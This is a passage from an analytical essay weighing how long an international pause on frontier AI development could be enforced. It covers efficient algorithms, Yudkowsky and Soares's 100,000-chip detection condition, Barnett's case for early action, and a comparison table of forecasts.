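Others disputed the claim that frightened governments wouldn't cheat. One reply said each side would always gain from having slightly more powerful AI than the agreed limit allowed, so more fear would lower the limit without reducing the temptation to break it. The original commenter answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would gain by cheating. Neither side offered evidence. The question matters because a government that receives an ambiguous tip, rather than the "unambiguous evidence" the supplement mentions, still has to decide whether to act on it.

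### One efficient algorithm

The most basic objection in the discussion was that someone might discover a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. Finding every large data centre would then achieve nothing. The commenter cited Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who had argued a year earlier that human-level AI would come from researchers who test ideas on toy models and publish them. Byrnes expected that once the new approach was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world would be able to train a superintelligence.

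A second participant replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so a small laboratory is unlikely to find such an algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gains they measured. But they measured how much compute a method saves in large runs, not how much its discovery took. The transformer was the largest scale-dependent gain, yet its inventors tested it on only eight older chips. This history supports Byrnes on where a new idea could come from, but it gives less support to the claim that the idea would then work on modest hardware, since the transformer's capabilities became apparent only on enormous clusters.

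The commenter wanted to restrict publication, limit advanced work to researchers with security clearances, and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Someone else pointed out that if both governments know the efficient algorithm, each can run it in secret, so the deal is no more stable than if the algorithm were public. The commenter largely conceded this and valued secrecy mainly for the delay. They expected human extinction within three years of such a discovery, even if only the two governments knew about it. No published plan addresses this case except by preventing the discovery.

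### The 100,000-chip condition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give a condition rather than a date. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that states can probably detect and monitor every relevant data centre as long as training a cutting-edge AI takes more than 100,000 chips.

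Their main reason is electricity. Large sites need transmission lines, which are nearly always above ground, and burying them is expensive and conspicuous. A bunker could generate its own power. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the American military complex inside Cheyenne Mountain, whose diesel generators could probably run about 10,000 advanced chips. They calculate that this would take about one tank truck of fuel a day, and that 200,000 chips would take 20.

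Running 10,000 chips on diesel would take about two truckloads a day, assuming 1.3 kW per chip, 4 kWh of electricity per litre and 40,000 litres per truck, so their estimate is about right. On the same assumptions, 1,000 chips would need one truckload every five days, which would attract no attention. Hydroelectric power would need no fuel deliveries. They expect states to notice a new nuclear plant, because governments have long experience of watching for them, but they don't discuss a site beside an existing power station.

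The condition is cautious about detection, since 100,000 H100e is ten times the minimum detectable by satellite and the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range for concealed sites. The premise that cutting-edge training takes that many chips is more doubtful. Even GPT-4.5 probably took 100,000 at most, and DeepSeek-V3 took about 2,000. The premise fits a leading company's whole research programme much better than a single training run.

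Counting chips also ignores progress in hardware. A training run that took 100,000 H100s takes about 40,000 B200s, so the condition fails even without better algorithms. Under a halt, the level that counts as "cutting-edge" would also stop rising, so better methods would further reduce the number of chips needed to reach it.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on covert AI research always needing enough compute to be detected. They want to outlaw research on better algorithms, which they think only hundreds or low thousands of people can do. They also warn that stopping AI development "gets harder every month". If past trends continue, the compute needed for a given capability will fall about 9% a month (3× a year), and the world's stock of chips will grow about 8% a month (2.5× a year).

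### Acting before the threshold is known

Barnett declines to name a date or a threshold. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to tell whether a model could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Governments might learn where the point of no return was only after passing it, so Barnett concludes that they should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal.

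The argument depends on some developments being hard to undo. Barnett classes the spread of chips as difficult to reverse, and the creation of a dangerous model, like algorithmic progress, as almost impossible to reverse. A leading open model, at about a terabyte, fits on a single portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A government that deleted its model in good faith could not prove to a rival that no copy remained. States could therefore lose the option of restraint before any crossover in training, as soon as one of them had a model worth hiding and a few chips to run it on.

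The dangers also compound, which a forecast that treats each trend separately will miss. Chips that nobody can trace do more harm if better algorithms let a small number of them train a dangerous model, and they make distributed training harder to police.

Barnett's reasoning is sound for measures whose burden is small compared with what they protect. Most of the recommendations are of this kind: fitting new chips with tamper-resistant location tracking, steering small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning it, and keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. They would be useful whether the crossover was two years away or twenty. The reasoning gives weaker support for an immediate halt, which would be a heavy burden, and Barnett says that the recommendations do not amount to one. No observation could show the reasoning to be wrong as a forecast,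 because it would support acting early at any date before the threshold was known.

### Which dates come from a model

| Source | Target | Assumed rates | Floor or hidden stock | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, covert branch | Intelligence explosion in a hidden project | Slowed algorithms, growing lawful compute | About 500,000 H100e hidden | More than 10 years after the deal | Model with judged inputs |
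| Astral Codex Ten | Dangerous AI on academic-grade hardware | None stated | Scattered small supercomputers | A few decades | Judgement |
| Lightcone staff member | Superintelligence | Algorithms slowed by scarce chips | None stated | 15 to 30 years | Judgement |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Cutting-edge AI | None stated | 100,000 chips | None; holds while training needs more | Judgement, with rough power estimates |
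| Barnett | Catastrophically dangerous AI | 3× to 60× a year, from other studies | A single consumer GPU as the extreme case | Declines to give one | Judgement |

Only the first row rests on an explicit model. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026) writes that members of the team behind that model had different intuitions about covert projects throughout and remain very uncertain. Larsen also thinks more effort could easily improve the analysis.

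All three dates in the table assume that governments have already restricted research or chips. They are estimates of how long an agreement would last if it worked, so a government can't use them to judge whether it has time to wait another year before signing one.
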